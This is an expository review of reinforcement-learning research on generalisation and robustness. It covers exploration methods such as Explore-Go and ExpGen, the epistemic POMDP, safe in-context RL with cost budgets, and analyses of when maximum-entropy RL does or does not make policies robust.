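Explore-Go, the method that Weltevrede and colleagues propose, changes only how each training episode begins:

1. The program draws a whole number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
2. For k steps, the agent follows a pure exploration policy, which ignores the task's reward and looks for new states.
3. Wherever this phase ends becomes the starting state of the episode. An agent with a memory clears it at this point.
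4. The ordinary learning algorithm takes over for the rest of the episode, including any exploration it normally does, and trains only on these later steps.

The random length of the exploration phase means that new starting states vary in their distance from the original one. From each new state, the agent follows its own policy to try to complete the task, and finds out where its preferred actions lead. As it improves, the targets along these routes become accurate. An agent that only passes through the same state while exploring does not find out where its preferred actions would lead from there. There is no exploration phase during tests.

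For the learner, Explore-Go amounts to an ordinary task with more varied starting states, so it also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which need data from their current policy. EDE uses parallel workers that explore at different strengths throughout training, and it works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data from other policies.

Exploration leaves the main agent with less data to learn from. With K = 50, the setting for Four Rooms, exploration takes up about 25 steps of a typical episode, and the main agent learns nothing from them. In the PPO version, a second agent uses these discarded steps to learn how to explore, which requires more computation but no further interaction with the environment.

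### Results in Four Rooms

In Four Rooms, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Contexts differ in the agent's starting position and direction, the goal and the doorways between the rooms. A context is reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of some training context. Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 200 contexts and tested on 200 unreachable ones whose doorway layouts did not appear in training. They ran each method with 20 random seeds for 8 million steps, including the steps that Explore-Go discards.

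Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO, even though it learned from less data and lowered PPO's training score. If anything, the comparison favoured the ordinary agents, because Weltevrede and colleagues tuned the settings for those agents on a separate set of unreachable contexts and reused them for Explore-Go, choosing only K afresh. Test scores varied little between K = 25, 50 and 100.

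More exploration alone did not produce the same gain. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with two DQN agents that explored more by other means. One used EDE's varied workers, whose exploration-bonus weights ranged from 0.45 to about 0.03. The other used a single weight of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for ordinary DQN. The agent with varied workers tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go did, yet it scored lower on the test contexts. Its value error was much higher than Explore-Go's and fell only slowly to about the level of ordinary DQN. The agent with the single high weight also tried more state-action pairs than ordinary DQN and stored more varied experience, but its value estimates were no more accurate, and it too generalised less well than Explore-Go.

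Weltevrede and colleagues took only the varied workers from EDE and replaced its ensemble with a bonus based on visit counts, so their comparison did not test EDE as a whole. The results still count against the simple view that an agent generalises better when it covers more of the training environments.

It is harder to establish whether value error is the reason. The most direct evidence is that when a version of Explore-Go also trained on the steps from the exploration phase, its value error rose and its test score fell. But the DQN agent stores only its latest 500,000 steps, so the exploratory steps also pushed out other experience, which may have contributed to the lower score. Weltevrede and colleagues write that their results "do not fully isolate or prove" the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

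Their explanation has also changed. The 2024 version used a smaller test with 40 training contexts. An agent with varied workers chose the best action in a larger share of reachable states than Explore-Go, but still did worse in both reachable and unreachable tests. Weltevrede and colleagues concluded at the time that what mattered was when an agent explores and how many tasks it can complete from start to finish. Choosing the best action in most states does not guarantee that an agent will complete a task. If a policy is right in 95% of states and its mistakes are scattered at random, it gets through a 15-step route without a mistake only 46% of the time. Explore-Go practises complete routes from many starting points, which could help even if the accuracy of the values in other states made no difference.

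### Results in other environments

In Four Rooms, the agent sees the whole maze at once, but in ViZDoom, which is based on the video game *Doom*, it has only a first-person view and has to remember what it has seen. Weltevrede and colleagues used a ViZDoom scenario in which the agent searches a labyrinth for a green vest. The agent could not move the vest, which had four possible locations in training and 14 in testing. Over 20 seeds, Explore-Go and a standard PPO-type agent with a memory reached similar training scores, but Explore-Go did significantly better in the test.

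The results were weaker on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. In Reacher an arm has to touch a target, and in Finger Turn a finger has to rotate an object into position. When the agents received exact positions and speeds as numbers, the 2024 version reported better test scores with Explore-Go over 10 seeds. With 30 seeds, the 2026 version found only a slight advantage "with questionable significance". When the agents received camera images, Explore-Go clearly helped only in Finger Turn. The agent it improved on there already used random cropping, a standard form of data augmentation, so exploration must have added some variety that cropping did not.

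*Explore-Go* reported no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 Procgen games. Test scores looked somewhat better in bigfish, plunder and starpilot and somewhat worse in chaser and ninja, but each game had only five seeds. In the three games where scores looked better, other objects keep moving whatever the player does, so even a poor explorer ends its exploration phase in a new situation. The researchers suspected that their exploring agent, which used random network distillation, found few interesting starting states in the other games. The 2026 paper does not return to Procgen.

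Most of the tasks in which Explore-Go has worked require the agent to reach a particular state, such as a goal square or a target position. An exploration phase does little harm there, because the agent can usually still reach the goal from wherever it ends up. In a game where a careless move ends the episode, the phase could end it before the agent has anything to learn from. Random actions were also enough to explore the cross and the two robot tasks, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they chose benchmarks where generalisation is hard, not ones where exploration is hard. They have not systematically compared exploration methods to see which produces the most useful starting states.

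## Should an agent explore after training has ended?

EDE and Explore-Go make the agent explore during training so that it will know what to do later. Even after thorough training, an agent will meet new levels where its best guess is wrong. Zero-shot generalisation rules out further updates to its network, but the agent can still try one thing, notice that it has failed and try another. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that the best policy for an unfamiliar environment often has to try alternatives in this way, even when a single image contains all the information the agent needs.

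They give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Every zoo has a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters live. The robot can learn to read all the training maps perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. It could instead look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. If the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through windows is the better policy there, but an algorithm that maximises training return will never choose it.

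### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the whole state, as in a card game where the other players' hands are hidden. The zoo is not a POMDP in the ordinary sense, because the map shows where the otters are. But the training maps are consistent with several ways of reading a new map, and the robot doesn't know which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as a hidden part of the state.

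Let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true environment, given the training data D. At the start of each episode, chance draws an environment from this distribution and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary states but not which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP, and a policy's value in it is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J(\pi,M)\big]$$

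If the probabilities assumed before training were correct, this value equals the policy's expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best one for the test. An MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, and standard algorithms search for one. An optimal policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode contain clues about the hidden part of the state.

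A guessing game shows how much exploration after training can matter. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, up to a limit of 20 guesses. Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has a 60% chance of showing a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. "Shirt" is the best single guess, but an agent that always answers "shirt" loses 20 points whenever the picture shows something else, so its expected return is −0.4 × 20 = −8. An agent that tries the categories in order of probability makes no mistakes for a shirt, one for a coat and two for a dress, so its expected return is −(0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −0.5.

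An agent without memory can't rule out guesses it has already tried, so it does best by guessing at random. The optimal probability of each guess is proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here the probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 19%, and they give an expected return of about −1.7.

Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with ten categories and 10,000 training pictures. Their DQN agent repeated its wrong guesses on new pictures. It did worse than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that used a process of elimination, although all three performed equally well in training. The researchers had filled the agent's stored experience with every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration in training can't explain the failure.

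Making the agent more random everywhere is also not enough, because it should be random only where it is uncertain. Neither epsilon-greedy nor an entropy bonus limits randomness in this way. Suppose a path forks 20 times, with the goal at the end of either the all-left or the all-right route, and any wrong ending sends the agent back to the start. Without memory, the best policy picks a direction at random at the first fork and sticks to it, which succeeds on half of all attempts. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%.

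### How ExpGen explores

Ghosh and colleagues' own algorithm, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and combines them. Where the four disagree, the combined policy spreads its probability over more actions. It therefore explores by acting more randomly, which is a slow way to get through a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, proposed ExpGen, which replaces the random actions with a policy trained to explore:

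1. Train one policy to visit as many different states as possible, ignoring the game's reward.
2. Train ten other policies on the game's reward in the usual way.
3. At each step of the test, compare the actions that the ten policies choose. If enough of them agree, take that action.
4. If they don't, follow the exploration policy for a random number of steps, then return to step 3.

The random number of steps prevents a loop in which the exploration policy moves the agent one square and the other ten policies immediately move it back.

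The reward for the exploration policy is

$$r_t=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{\text{near}}\rVert$$

where the second state is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode. The agent earns more when its surroundings look unlike anything it has seen in that episode. Zisselman and colleagues call this maximum-entropy exploration, but the entropy is that of the states the agent visits. Maximum-entropy RL instead rewards randomness in the actions. An agent that walks down every corridor in a fixed order has high state entropy and no action entropy at all. It needs a memory to do this, so the exploration policy has one.

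ExpGen depends on the exploration policy working in new levels, and there is good evidence that it does. After training on 200 maze levels, the exploration policy's own score was only 1.7% lower on new levels, while the score of a policy trained on the game's reward fell by 38.8%. The drops were 8.5% and 27.5% in jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in miner. In maze, the exploration policy also achieved over 90% of the score of a wall follower, which always keeps to the wall on one side, so its small drop there isn't the result of exploring poorly in all levels. The 1.7% may be a favourable figure, since a separate comparison of distance settings in maze found drops of between 8% and 20%.

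Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a reward gives the agent a particular route to memorise in each level, whereas exploring doesn't depend on where the goal is. They leave a theoretical explanation as an open problem.

### Which Procgen games gained

Both agents in this table trained on 200 levels of each game:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | ExpGen, training | ExpGen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
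| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Leaper | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

ExpGen's test scores correspond to solving 83% of new levels in maze and 74% in heist. Maze is the clearest evidence that exploring at test time helps, because the two agents' training scores there hardly differ. Replacing the exploration policy with random actions cut the maze test score to 6.2, so most of the gain came from exploring well rather than from having ten policies.

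ExpGen improved scores in dodgeball only slightly, and a method based on data augmentation scored higher, at 4.2. Zisselman and colleagues wondered whether the game needs a completely different approach. EDE, unlike ExpGen, did well on new dodgeball levels but poorly in heist. It also scored far higher than ExpGen on dodgeball's training levels. Much of the difficulty in dodgeball therefore seems to lie in learning those levels, which exploring at test time can't fix.

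The best amount of test-time exploration also varied between games. Zisselman and colleagues chose separately for each game how many of the ten policies had to agree on an action. They required eight in heist and six in maze. In five games, including leaper and starpilot, they required only one. Any action meets that requirement, so the agent never explored in those games. ExpGen did better overall on the benchmark when its ten policies were trained with IDAAC instead of PPO, but the IDAAC version scored only 2.8 in dodgeball.

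### Later work on exploring at test time

Exploring at test time has since worked on a real robot. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, people steered a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes while software hid the hole's shape, so they had to explore. The robot then learned to copy them from the full camera images. After training on two shapes, square and star, it inserted two unfamiliar shapes in 100% and 96% of attempts, compared with 20% and 17% for a robot that copied people who could see the hole. Adding visual noise instead of hiding the hole also helped, but too much noise made the demonstrators fail, and the benefit mostly disappeared.

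The value of exploring also depends on whether the designer cares about average or worst-case return. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The recordings show that the first pays 0.5 on average and contain nothing about the second. An agent that heavily penalises uncertainty never tries the second machine. One that maximises its average return over the possible environments tries it briefly and then picks the better machine. If ten tries are enough to tell which is better, trying the second machine loses 3 points when it pays 0.2 on average and gains 30 when it pays 0.8. On 33 standard datasets, the paper's full method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods,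 with its clearest advantage on low-quality data.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) compared existing exploration methods on agents whose environment suddenly changed and found that the most useful kind depended on the task. A mid-episode change also breaks the epistemic POMDP's assumption that the environment stays fixed. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests language-model agents by changing the rules mid-episode without warning, so that the agents have to explore again.

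### When a wrong action can be disastrous

In maze and heist, a wrong turn only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues warn that in some domains "a wrong action can lead to a disaster" and that the agent should then hedge its exploration at test time. They suggest giving the agent several estimates of each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average. The agent would not take an action if the estimates agreed that its advantage was low.

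They did not test this hedge. It could work for familiar dangers, because several policies may disagree about the best way forward and still all rate driving into a wall as bad. It is less promising for dangers that never appeared in training, because ExpGen explores where its policies have proved unreliable, and advantage estimates learned from the same levels may be unreliable there too.

The value of exploring depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. In a variant of an example by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent can do nothing for a reward of 0 or take one of two actions, A and B. In half of the possible environments A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −2, and in the other half the rewards are swapped. Over ten steps, an agent that tries A and switches if necessary gets either 10 or −2 + 9 = 7, an average of 8.5. Now suppose a wrong first choice breaks the machine,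 and the agent gets −2 on every step. Trying A then gives either 10 or −20, an average of −5, so the agent should do nothing.

Recent experiments use a cost budget to limit the damage. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that adapts to a new task by using its earlier attempts as input, without changing its weights. In one task it had to find a hidden goal on a nine-by-nine grid with 25 hidden obstacles, and each step on an obstacle had a cost of 1. Over repeated episodes its return rose and its costs fell. Its return was also higher with a larger budget, which suggests that a tight budget limits useful exploration as well as harm.

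These agents can still exceed their cost budgets. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a related agent that makes actions with a higher predicted immediate cost, ĉ, less likely by weighting each action's probability by exp(−λĉ). The weight λ rises after an episode that exceeds the budget. Compared with a similar agent without this correction, the agent had a lower average cost in all five environments and a lower final return in four. It still exceeded its budget in about 14% to 18% of episodes in four environments, two with simulated running tasks and two with navigation tasks. In one of these four, it exceeded the budget more often than the other agent, even though its average cost was lower.

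The correction also starts at zero, so it can't protect the agent in its first episode. And because it is based only on immediate costs, it can miss an action that is harmless now but leads to harm later. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the second weakness by using predicted future cost, which makes it similar to Zisselman and colleagues' proposed hedge. All these experiments reset the agent after each episode, so no mistake is permanent.

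The main results on permanent mistakes are theorems. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

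Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, where ExpGen would explore. They assume that what the agent learns in one state also applies, less reliably, to similar states. Under this and some standard assumptions, both the average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrink towards zero. Without such assumptions, asking for help is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

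The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. Plaut and colleagues' bound on total regret grows with the number of steps T as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 16 times as many steps. With five, it takes about 4,000 times as many.

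## Does rewarding random actions make a policy robust?

EDE and ExpGen steer an agent towards what it does not yet know, whereas maximum-entropy RL gives it extra reward for choosing its actions at random, even after it has learned the task. Engineers had noticed that policies trained this way often kept working when the robot or its surroundings changed. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove that the extra reward produces this robustness and to find out which changes such a policy can withstand.

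### From changed rewards to changed dynamics

Their proof starts with changes to the reward. Suppose one action has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. An adversary who knows the policy may replace these with any rewards r̃ that satisfy

$$\sum_a \exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big)\le 2$$

A limit of 2 is the lowest that still includes the original rewards. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can push the agent's reward down to about 1.31 by giving the unused action a very high reward. The maximum-entropy policy with α = 1 takes the better action only 73% of the time, and the adversary's most damaging choice then gives both actions a reward of 1.62. For any policy in this example, the worst-case return equals the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy, minus log 2, so maximising return plus entropy also maximises the worst-case return.

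Changed dynamics are harder to handle. Eysenbach and Levine convert each change in the probability of a transition into a change in reward, but this works only if the agent trains on a different reward from the one they want to protect. For an episode of T steps with positive rewards r, the agent trains on the pessimistic reward

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H[s'\mid s,a]$$

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm gives low rewards more weight: a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. The entropy term favours states in which the outcome of an action is already noisy, since an adversary has less to exploit there.

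The uncertainty set depends on a measure of how far the changed dynamics p̃ lie from the training dynamics p. For an episode τ, it is

$$d(p,\tilde p;\tau)=\sum_{s_t\in\tau}\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\,da'\,ds'$$

This number is large if a transition that was likely in training becomes very unlikely. The set contains all dynamics for which the average of d, over the episodes that the policy produces in training, is at most ε. The adversary can spend this budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the worst-case return:

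$$\min_{\tilde p}\;J(\pi,\tilde p)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big)$$

On the right is the sum of pessimistic rewards and action entropies that the policy collects in the training environment. (Eysenbach and Levine's statement also has an entropy bonus on the left, but their proof starts from the ordinary return.)

### A missing term in the bound

The bound can't be right exactly as printed. Suppose an episode lasts one step, the reward is always 1, the policy picks each of two actions equally often, and two next states are equally likely. The logarithm of the reward is then 0 and each entropy is log 2, so the formula gives a lower bound of exp(log 4) = 4 on the return, but the return is 1 under any dynamics.

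The error arises because the proof replaces the limit ε with a penalty. The two problems have the same solution, but their values differ by ε. The correct bound subtracts ε inside the exponential:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\;J(\pi,\tilde p)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T-\varepsilon\big)$$

In the example, ε is log 4 and the bound is exactly 1. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) subtract the budget in a related bound and note that earlier formulations left out either the budget or the entropy weight.

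For a fixed budget, the correction is the same for every policy, so an agent that trains on the pessimistic reward still maximises a lower bound on its worst-case return. The correction matters more for the claim that a more random policy is more robust. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, when states and actions are discrete,

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;T\cdot\mathbb E\big[\mathcal H_\pi[a\mid s]\big]$$

A policy that picks evenly among four actions for ten steps thus has a budget of at least 10 × 1.39 = 13.9. A higher entropy weight does enlarge the set of dynamics the policy can withstand, as the paper concludes, but each extra unit of ε divides the guaranteed return by e, or about 2.7. At the exact value of ε in the proof, the policy's entropy cancels out of the corrected bound, so the guarantee covers more dynamics but the guaranteed return is no higher.

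### What the theorem does not cover

Eysenbach and Levine state that the guarantee does not apply to the reward the agent trains on. Most users of maximum-entropy RL train on the reward they care about, so the guarantee covers a different one. If the noise in the dynamics is the same everywhere, the covered reward is proportional to exp(T × training reward), where T is the number of steps in an episode. In a 100-step episode, two actions whose training rewards differ by 0.1 differ by a factor of about 22,000 in the covered reward. A user could train on the pessimistic reward instead, but unless the noise is the same everywhere, calculating it requires a good model of the dynamics.

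The uncertainty set is also unusual. Eysenbach and Levine did not relate it to the sets normally used in robust control and robust RL, and they warned that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, described the link between entropy and robustness to changed dynamics as weak and limited to specific sets.

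Ashlag and colleagues later proved that neither entropy nor any other bonus that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics can equal the loss from a worst-case change in the dynamics for every reward. Consider again a constant reward, where the return is the same under all dynamics and the loss is therefore zero. A bonus that ignores the reward would then have to be zero in every problem, including those where the loss is not zero. Entropy can provide a bound, but an exact solution requires optimising against the uncertainty set, which is often much harder.

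### A worked example with Gaussian noise

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their set with a one-dimensional problem in which states and actions lie between −10 and 10. In training, the next state follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around a value that depends linearly on the state and the action. The adversary shifts the centre of the curve by β and widens its standard deviation to √2. Write x for the gap between the next state and the centre of the training curve. The ratio of the two densities is

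$$\frac{p}{\tilde p}=\sqrt2\,\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(x-\beta)^2}{4}\Big)=\sqrt2\,\exp\Big(\frac{\beta^2}{2}-\frac{(x+\beta)^2}{4}\Big)$$

Integrating over all x gives a factor of √(4π), and integrating over the actions gives a factor of 20. The adversary can therefore choose any shift that satisfies

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\log\big(20\sqrt2\sqrt{4\pi}\big)=\frac{\beta^2}{2}+4.61\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{T}$$

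The paper's constant is about 5.65. Its derivation uses a density ratio of 2 instead of √2 and then introduces another factor of 2 in the last line. With a budget of 5 per step, the corrected condition allows shifts of up to 0.89, while the printed condition allows none.

If the adversary shifts the curve without widening it, the integral over all x is infinite, so a policy's guarantee covers a shift only if the adversary also adds noise. Even the training dynamics have an infinite d when compared with themselves. If the integral runs only from −10 to 10, their d is log 400, or 5.99 per step. A budget of 5 would then include the noisier, shifted dynamics but exclude the ones the agent trained on. This means that d is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a set defined by it need not be a neighbourhood of the training environment.

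### The robot tests of 2021

The same paper's experiments were more encouraging. Eysenbach and Levine used soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known maximum-entropy algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. They first changed the masses of simulated robots after training and compared SAC with two methods that train an agent against an adversary to make it robust. With a high entropy weight, SAC did at least as well as these more complicated methods.

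In the pusher task, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. In the test, a row of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, stood across the usual route. An agent with almost no entropy bonus always pushed the puck along the same route and nearly always hit the blocks. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got round them. The agents used the same code and differed only in entropy weight (0.00001 against 0.01), so the comparison isolates the effect of entropy well. When the researchers instead knocked the puck sideways after 20 steps, only the agent with the highest entropy weight coped with the larger displacements.

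In another experiment, agents learned to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm found the most harmful shift in the hole's position. Both kinds of agent succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent solved the task, and at larger shifts neither did.

Adding random noise to an ordinary policy's actions does not have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past them and became more random only afterwards. It often got round a new L-shaped obstacle. An ordinary policy with added noise could also get round the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised regions on the way.

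These results support a simpler idea than the theorem, which is that an agent that has practised many routes may still have one left when another is blocked. The theorem does not cover the pusher test, because a solid block makes impossible some moves that were possible in training. This means p̃ is zero where p is not, so d is infinite.

Random actions also don't always produce many routes. In 2025, Ashlag and colleagues ran a similar test on a manipulation task, with an obstacle on the best path. They found that an agent rewarded for random actions tends to vary its movements around one main route, and can fail badly if a large obstacle blocks that route. An agent rewarded for visiting varied states (state entropy, which ExpGen's exploration policy also maximises) often went round the obstacle. This advantage shrank when the learner used few trial runs to evaluate its policy.

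### A state where only a few actions work

Random actions do little harm where many actions are about equally good, but much more where only a few are good. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that, because of this difference, rewarding random actions can make a fully trained agent choose the wrong behaviour even when the environment has not changed.

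In one toy problem, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state and any other number takes it to a bad state. It then picks another number. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99. A standard agent should go to the good state and pick a number near zero.

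A maximum-entropy agent ranks states by their soft value, which includes the entropy bonuses it can still collect:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\alpha\log\int\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,da$$

With α = 1, the agent in the good state spreads its choices over the safe interval, which has length 0.2, and almost never risks losing 20. The soft value there is 0.99 + log 0.2 = −0.62. (The entropy of a continuous choice is negative when the interval is shorter than 1.) In the bad state the agent can pick any number, so the soft value is −0.99 + log 2 = −0.30, and the agent prefers the bad state because this value is higher.

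The good state yields 1.98 more in discounted reward but reduces the entropy bonus by α log 10, or 2.30α, because only a tenth of the numbers work. The agent therefore prefers the good state only if α is below 1.98/2.30 = 0.86. If one number in a hundred worked, α would have to be below 0.43.

Zhang and colleagues discount the final reward on the last step in the proof of their general result, but not when they calculate the toy values in their appendix. Their values of −0.603 and −0.304 are calculated from the start of the problem. The appendix's convention moves the threshold to 0.87 but does not change the conclusion.

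The ideal maximum-entropy policy is less extreme than this ranking suggests, since it would still go to the good state about 42% of the time. SAC did worse, ending almost every episode in the bad state. It normally draws its actions from a single bell-shaped curve, which cannot cover both halves of the range well, and in the experiment the curve ended up centred on the wrong half. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice.

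### Building the trap into any environment

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy problem into a procedure for environments with continuous actions:

1. Pick any state and insert an extra state before each of the states that can follow it.
2. In the extra state, let one range of actions lead on to the original next state. Let another range end the episode, with a reward that the designer chooses.
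3. Adjust the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending the episode. Together these can give the extra state any soft value.
4. Add a reward for continuing that makes up for the discount on the extra step, so that the best ordinary policy stays the same.

The maximum-entropy policy in the chosen state depends on the soft values of what comes next, so the designer can turn it into any policy. Repeating this in every state can reduce the maximum-entropy policy's return to that of the worst policy in the original environment, while the best ordinary policy keeps its full return. More data or longer training would not help, because the bad policy is the correct solution to the maximum-entropy problem.

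This proves that such environments exist, but not that they are common. Lowering the entropy weight removes the trap in the toy problem, but Zhang and colleagues show that for any weight, some reward for the bad state brings the trap back.

### SAC against PPO

To see whether such traps occur in realistic control problems, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO in six simulated environments. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a vehicle along a path at high speed, flying a quadrotor and making a four-legged robot walk. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping on one leg.

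The quadrotor results show how much precision matters. SAC quickly learned to fly a simplified model in which two rotors were fixed and the agent controlled only overall thrust and pitch. When the agent had to set the speeds of all four rotors, SAC failed every time, while PPO learned the task.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. They trained a second network on SAC's own data to predict ordinary values, without entropy bonuses. At one point when the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's soft values, which include those bonuses, were highest for an action that took it further off course. The ordinary values were high only in a small region of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO had learned one of these actions.

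The same distortion helped SAC in two other tasks. In the wall task, PPO earned an immediate reward for getting closer to the goal, so it moved straight towards it and got stuck in front of the wall. Its policy became less random before it had found the way round. The entropy bonus kept SAC trying other directions until it got past. In the hopping task, the soft values favoured a risky forward lean that looked poor at that stage of training but later led to higher rewards.

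Zhang and colleagues then built a version called SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the soft and ordinary values of a sample of actions in each state. Where the two differ too much, the agent updates its policy with the ordinary values. It still earns a bonus for choosing randomly in the current state, but it ignores possible later bonuses. The table gives average scores with standard deviations. Higher is better, and scores in the first two tasks are negative.

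| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed entropy weight of 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatically tuned weight | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement is clearest in the quadrotor task, where the adaptive version roughly halved the loss and was much more consistent. It is less certain in the vehicle task because the scores vary so much. Automatic tuning, a common feature of SAC, changes the entropy weight in all states at once and made quadrotor performance worse. The adaptive fix also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, in all three tasks, though its quadrotor performance remained very poor. Zhang and colleagues offer SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical method, because comparing the two sets of values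 across all possible actions is unrealistic when an action has many dimensions.

### Entropy with penalties for failure

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that entropy can keep an agent away from failure states it must avoid, such as falling over. They measured robustness by whether the agent still avoids failure when noise disturbs its actions, not by whether it keeps a high return.

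They begin with agents that cannot take unsafe actions, meaning actions that make later failure unavoidable. The entropy of a policy in any state is then at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. In their grid world, an agent has four moves in open squares and three next to a cliff, so its maximum entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.10 there. The agent can collect more entropy by staying away from the edge, so it also avoids moves that lead towards it. As the researchers raised the entropy weight, the agent's most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal.

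An agent that doesn't know which actions are unsafe can learn to avoid them from a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any entropy weight, a high enough penalty makes the probability of every unsafe action as small as the designer likes. The probability never reaches zero, because a maximum-entropy policy gives every action some chance. But above a certain finite penalty, the most likely action in every state is safe, so a designer can deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

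They tested such policies on a pendulum that starts upright. The reward draws it towards a lean of 40°, from which the motor is too weak to recover, and the agent fails if the pendulum passes 90°. The researchers trained SAC without noise, using 25 random seeds for each entropy weight, and then added random disturbances to the motor commands, which range from −2 to 2. The table shows how often the agent avoided failure:

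| Entropy weight | Disturbance up to 0.4 | Up to 1.0 | Up to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Agents with a higher weight held the pendulum closer to upright, which earned less reward but left more room for error. In a hopping task with disturbances of up to 0.5, the success rate rose from 31% at a weight of 0.1 to 92% at 0.8. The hopper also moved more slowly, and at high weights some agents learned to stand still. Results there varied widely between training runs.

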